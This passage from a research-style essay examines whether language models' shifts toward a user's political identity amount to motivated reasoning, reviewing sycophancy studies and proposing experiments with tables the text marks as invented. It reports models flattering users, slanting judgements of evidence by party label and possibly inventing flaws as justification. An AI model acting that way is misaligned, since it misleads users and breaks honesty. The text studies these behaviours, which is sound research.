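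### The experiment still to do

None of these experiments tests whether a model scrutinises the same study more closely when its result is unwelcome to the user's group. The closest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' experiment, in which models left out one side's facts more often when the prompt stated an identity. But the models may have reasoned the same way and changed only what they reported.

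A direct test would adapt the method that Lord, Ross and Lepper used for the death penalty:

1. Describe an invented study of whether a gun law reduced shootings, in two versions that differ only in the result.
2. Show each version to the model in many new conversations. Describe the user as a Democrat or a Republican, add a label that should not matter, or say nothing about the user.
3. Ask the model to list the study's flaws and rate its methods from 0 to 10.
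4. In other conversations, ask for the rating before revealing the result.

The average ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| User | The law worked | The law failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Democrat | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Republican | 6.3 | 6.9 | −0.6 |

The model's own prior could legitimately produce the difference of 0.6 found with no label. The user's identity would explain the rise to 1.6 and the fall to −0.6. The ratings made before the result was known would show whether the label had simply made the model harsher or more lenient about every study.

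Even with this pattern, the model may have changed only its stated answer, since it might invent objections to please a Democrat without thinking any worse of the study. Suppose it lists six flaws for the Democrat and rates the study 5.6. An experimenter could check by giving those six flaws to the same model in a new conversation that doesn't mention the user, and asking for a rating. If the rating is still about 5.6, the selection of flaws is enough to explain the lower score. If it returns to about 6.4, the label lowered the score in some other way, and the list was probably only a justification.

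A probe trained to read the model's estimate of a study's quality would add a check. If the probe's reading fell along with the model's rating, the model's belief probably changed too. If the reading stayed the same, it is more likely that only the stated rating changed. The experimenter would have to train the probe on non-political studies, in conversations with no information about the user, because otherwise it might learn to detect the party label instead of the model's opinion of the study.

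## What could take the place of a motive in a model without self-interest

Suppose the experiment on gun-law studies came out as in the invented table, and further checks showed that the user's party had changed the model's judgement as well as its reported rating. A critic could still deny that this was motivated reasoning, because a language model gains nothing from any conclusion. The argument has three premises:

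1. Motivated reasoning requires a motive.
2. A motive requires the reasoner to have something at stake.
3. A language model has nothing at stake.

If all three are true, a model's identity-conditioned shifts can't be motivated reasoning, however closely they resemble it.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and it is worth keeping because without it any slanted thinking would count as motivated reasoning. Sanitioso's participants would qualify, though they judged themselves more extraverted just because he had asked whether they were. The other two premises are less certain.

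### Whether a motive needs a stake

Kunda's broad definition of a motive doesn't require the reasoner to benefit. People often want a conclusion to be true for someone else's sake. A juror may want a stranger to be innocent, and a teacher may want a struggling pupil's essay to be good. So a model's lack of a personal stake in the user's political identity does not by itself rule out a motive.

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from research on cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger originally proposed that holding two contradictory beliefs is enough to make people uncomfortable and lead them to change one. Hundreds of later experiments narrowed this claim. As Kunda describes them, people changed their attitudes only when what they had done made them look foolish or wicked. Steele and Liu found that the change disappeared when people had another way to boost their self-image. In these experiments,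 inconsistency changed people's attitudes only when it threatened the self. If all motivated reasoning worked like this, a system with no self to threaten couldn't do it.

Kunda thought it was a mistake to generalise from these experiments, because nearly all of them used the same procedure, in which people say or do something they disagree with. She argued that other worries, such as "my date may be unpleasant", could start the same process. In a 1960 study by William McGuire, people who became convinced that an event was likely also came to see it as more desirable, presumably because they wanted the future they would live in to be pleasant. These examples show that a person's stake need not be their self-image, but they don't settle whether a reasoner with no stake at all can have a motive.

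A functional account of goals would allow a model to have goals without self-interest. It defines a goal as a state that picks out an outcome, steers behaviour toward that outcome, and finds another route when something blocks the first. The goals in Thagard and Kunda's program worked roughly like this, even though nothing could go well or badly for the program itself. When its first way of resisting an unwelcome conclusion failed, the program tried a second.

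An experimenter can distinguish a goal from a habit by testing whether a model switches to a new argument when its first one no longer applies. If a model faults an unwelcome study for its small sample, the experimenter can enlarge the sample to 50,000 people and ask again. A model with only a habit of complaining about samples would now accept the study, while one with a goal of rejecting it would keep finding other objections, such as the choice of control group.

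This test is broad enough that a chess program has the goal of winning, though few people would say that it wants to win. That breadth is acceptable here because the question is whether a goal distorts a judgement. A chess program that overrated its position because it was built to win would have the same fault as an overconfident player, whether or not it cared about the game.

Premise 3 is more plausible, at least within a single conversation. Ratings alter a model's internal numbers during training, but a released model that annoys a user normally loses nothing by it. Training pressure explains where a disposition came from, but not what it aims at. People enjoy sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but someone eating cake isn't trying to survive. Training could likewise leave a model with a goal of winning approval, or merely with a habit of agreeing.

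If the functional account is right, premise 2 is false and the argument from self-interest fails. It doesn't follow that any model has a directional goal. A trained disposition to please is the best candidate for such a goal, but audience tuning, stereotypes and role-play could also explain why a model's answers follow the user's politics.

### A trained disposition to please

The classic evidence that ratings teach models to agree comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected for training, each labeled with the reply people preferred. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how well each feature predicted people's preferences.

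Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best. People also preferred truthful replies, and no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies with the model that had predicted ratings during Claude 2's training, stronger selection increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

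Newer evidence makes the role of ratings look smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared three collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, the figures were almost equal (15.8% and 14.3%). The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, still tended to prefer the more agreeable reply, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

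This weakens the idea that raters generally want flattery. But as the researchers point out, a model that earns high ratings for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

AI judges can add to the pressure to agree. The same researchers had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid awkward corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model with these instructions and others with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked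 values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The experiment shows how a developer could accidentally train a model to agree, but not how often that happens.

Users supply a further incentive. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In one of their three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. Participants the model sided with became surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies more highly and were more inclined to use the model again.

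Here the developer has a stake, because it gains when customers come back. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. But their comparison may exaggerate how much people like agreement, because the alternative was a model that disapproved of what the participants had done. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much participants were drawn to praise and how much they were avoiding criticism.

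None of this work varied a user's group identity. If a disposition to please also makes models shift with a user's identity, they should move toward whatever the user would like to hear, whether or not a political group is involved. Timoneda's result on pineapple pizza fits this prediction. The shift should also grow when training rewards agreement more. Training on ratings can't be the whole cause, because the models in Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiment tended to match the user's politics before any such training.

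### Tuning a message to an audience

People adjust what they say to their listeners even when they have no evident stake in the subject. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the best-known demonstration, a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted kindly or unkindly, then described him in writing to a listener who had to identify him. The experimenters told some participants that the listener liked the man and others that the listener disliked him. Participants who were told the listener liked him wrote more favourable descriptions.

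When participants later tried to recall the original essay, they remembered it as more like the description they had written, even if the experimenters first asked them two weeks afterwards. Psychologists call this effect "saying is believing". It disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the listener's attitude was not enough to cause it.

Philip Tetlock found a similar effect on political opinions in his research on accountability. In a 1983 study summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people who expected to justify their views to a liberal or a conservative moved their stated positions toward that person's. Only those who didn't know the other person's views thought in more complex ways, and their positions did not shift.

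In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) built this into a broader theory, proposing that people who know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed to a position take the easy course of adopting one the audience will accept. In an interview with GovExec (2017), Tetlock compared this to conformity and obedience, and said that accountability improves judgement only under particular conditions, one of which is that people don't know the audience's views.

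These experiments are a closer human parallel to a chatbot than identity-protective cognition is. In Tetlock's study, the listener's political views set the direction, as the user's do in a conversation with a chatbot. A participant could move left for one listener and right for another, just as a model does for different users. A committed partisan would probably hold much the same position for both.

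The parallel is weaker for private beliefs. Echterhoff and colleagues found that speakers' memories shifted after they had tailored a message to a member of their own group, but not after they had tailored one to an outsider. The difference depended on how much the speakers trusted the listener's judgement of other people. So people can adjust their words for an audience without coming to believe them, and the audience's group membership affects whether they come to believe them. A model belongs to neither party, so we can't tell from these results whether its own estimate would change to match what it says.

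An experimenter could use a version of Higgins and Rholes's design to test whether a model's slanted summary changes its own later judgement. The model would first summarise mixed evidence about a gun law for a conservative user. The experimenter would then delete every mention of the user, leave the original evidence and the summary in the conversation, and ask for the probability that the law worked. In a control condition, the experimenter would delete the summary too. If the slanted summary moved the estimate even though the full evidence was still there, the model would be doing something like what people do when they come to believe what they have said. The effect would end with the conversation unless the system stored the summary.

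Audience tuning also leaves the question of motives open, since people tune their messages to be liked, polite or understood. It replaces a wish to protect one's group with a wish to get on with the listener. But it makes two distinctive predictions. The model's answer should shift to suit whoever will read it, even if someone else asked the question. And by Tetlock's reasoning, the shift should be smaller if the model committed to an answer before learning about the user.

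### Inference from a stereotype

To please a user or tailor a message to them, a model needs some information about what the user thinks. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied how models infer who their users are. They wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which users asked three small models for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or social class. The items users mentioned were either neutral or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men.

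The researchers trained probes to predict the user's group from each model's activations. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classed the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. The models hardly ever named the stereotyped group when the user asked, "What is my race?" But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama 3.1 for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

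Stereotypes could override what users said about themselves. When users stated one gender and then discussed hobbies or foods associated with another, the probe for Llama classified them as the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, before taking each reading. The probes may therefore show what a model guesses when prompted to guess, rather than what it computes in an ordinary reply. But when the researchers pushed the activations toward the group the user had stated, the models mentioned that group more often in their answers. The information therefore seems able to influence what a model writes.

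They didn't study political groups or ask about contested facts. The closest evidence that a description of the user affects agreement comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The researchers wrote messages from fictional users that invited agreement, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a paragraph about the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A paragraph about a different user made little difference.

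A tendency to agree can't explain this by itself, because the message contained the user's claim with or without the description. The description must have added something, perhaps by making the claim seem more sincere or by helping the model guess what else the user believed.

A stereotype might also move a model's answer even if the model has no wish to please the user. In training text, the word "Republican" often appears near certain claims about guns and taxes, so the label alone could make those claims more probable in a reply. If so, the answer should move toward the group's typical view even when the user has said that they disagree with it. Fu and colleagues reported something like this for two models, although some of the opinions in their prompts may have supported the wrong side.

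### Role-play and implied requests

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. This lets us use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without claiming that the model literally believes or wants anything. A model has learned from text by many kinds of people, so it can continue a conversation in many voices. A user who opens with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may lead the model to answer as a like-minded friend would.

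Such a character could show every sign of motivated reasoning. It might recall convenient facts, look for flaws in unwelcome studies and sincerely describe itself as fair. The motive would belong to the character and not to the model, just as an actor can work through a jealous husband's reasoning without being jealous.

That distinction is clear for an actor, who has opinions apart from his character's, but less clear for a model. When Christian and Mazor told models to judge a dispute as if they didn't know which side was the user's, the models couldn't reliably do so. If a model has no separate judgement, there seems to be little point in insisting that only the character was biased.

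In a simpler version of this explanation, the model plays no character and obeys an implied request. Törnberg and Schimmel favour audience tuning but accept that such obedience plays some part. The German study found similar effects for "I am" and "You are", which fits both versions.

If the model is answering an implied request, an explicit request for something else should override it. For example, a user could explain that a form adds everyone's party to the prompt, and ask for the answer anyone else would get. If the model is role-playing instead, this explanation should have much the same effect, provided it leads the model to play a different character. Role-play also predicts that small changes of genre should matter, so the same party label should have more effect in a chatty exchange between friends than in a request for an encyclopedia entry.

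### What the model lacks

On Kahan's account, human partisans risk losing friends if they dissent from their group. A model has no friends in either party, so telling a Republican that a gun law worked usually leads to nothing worse than the user ending the conversation.

A model also has no evident self-image to protect. Developers train models to describe themselves as helpful and honest, but none of the experiments on users' identities has tested whether a threat to that description biases an answer. Steele and Liu's result suggests testing this by praising the model's fairness beforehand, which should reduce the bias if something like a self-image is involved. Models also lack bodily arousal, but this matters less because Kunda thought that other cues could have the same effect.

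A model's answers still lean systematically in one direction, and the model can partly infer which answer the user wants. In training, agreement sometimes earned a higher score. An incentive affects a person's reasoning through anticipation, such as expecting to lose friends, whereas training has already changed the model before the question arrives, so it doesn't need to anticipate anything.

### Whether to call it motivated reasoning

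The case for calling a model's reasoning "motivated" is strongest if we care mainly about how the reasoning goes wrong. If a model searched for flaws in a study because its user's party would dislike the result, and found new flaws when the old ones no longer applied, it would be doing what Kunda's theory describes. The model would gain nothing from its conclusion, but we also use the term for the juror who wants a stranger to be innocent and has nothing to gain. Mirtaheri and Belkin already use it for models, but much more loosely, whenever a hint changes the answer.

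The argument against the term is that it implies an explanation nobody has established. Kahan's warning about circular explanations applies more strongly to models. We have independent evidence that people want things, but with a model, the shift itself is often the only evidence of a goal. Stereotypes or implied requests could produce the same shift without one. Batzner and colleagues preferred "personalization" for a similar reason, and Törnberg and Schimmel use "accommodation".

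The second case is stronger at present because evidence for a goal is lacking, not because the model lacks self-interest. An experiment could therefore change this conclusion.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment would begin with a claim on which the evidence is mixed, such as that a certain gun law reduced shootings. Suppose a model puts the probability at 60% when it knows nothing about the user and at 45% when the user is a Republican (again, the numbers are invented). The experimenter could then make four changes, one at a time:

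- **Dissent.** The Republican user adds that they think the law worked.
- **Reader.** The prompt explains that only a group of Democrats will see the answer, and that the user won't.
- **Form.** The prompt explains that a form adds every user's party automatically, and the user asks for the answer anyone else would get.
- **Training.** The experimenter trains two copies of the model on non-political conversations, rewarding one for agreeing with users and the other for accuracy, then repeats the original test on both.

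If only one explanation were true, the results should look roughly like this:

| Change | Disposition to please | Audience tuning | Stereotype alone | Role-play or implied request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Above 60% | Above 60% | Still near 45% | No clear prediction |
| Reader | Near 60% if a goal, near 45% if a habit | Above 60% | Between 45% and 60% | Near 45% |
| Form | Partly back to 60% | Near 45% | Near 45% | Near 60% |
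| Training | Larger shift in the copy rewarded for agreeing | Similar shift in both | Similar shift in both | Similar shift in both |

If a model is disposed to please, the result for the form is hard to predict, because a user who asks for an untailored answer may be pleased to get one. Sharma and colleagues found that the model predicting ratings favoured more truthful replies when the user had asked for the truth. The dissent condition needs a control in which a third person gives the same opinion, as in BASIL. Real models probably combine several of these causes, so intermediate results are likely, and we would learn more from the pattern across the four changes than from any one of them.

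Changing the reader is the most useful of the four because it can separate a goal of pleasing the user from a habit of agreeing. A goal of pleasing the user gives a model no reason to slant an answer the user will never see. In Shapira and colleagues' similar test with exam questions, hiding the answer from the user made little difference. If party labels gave the same result, audience tuning would be a poor explanation, and any disposition to please would look more like a habit than a goal.
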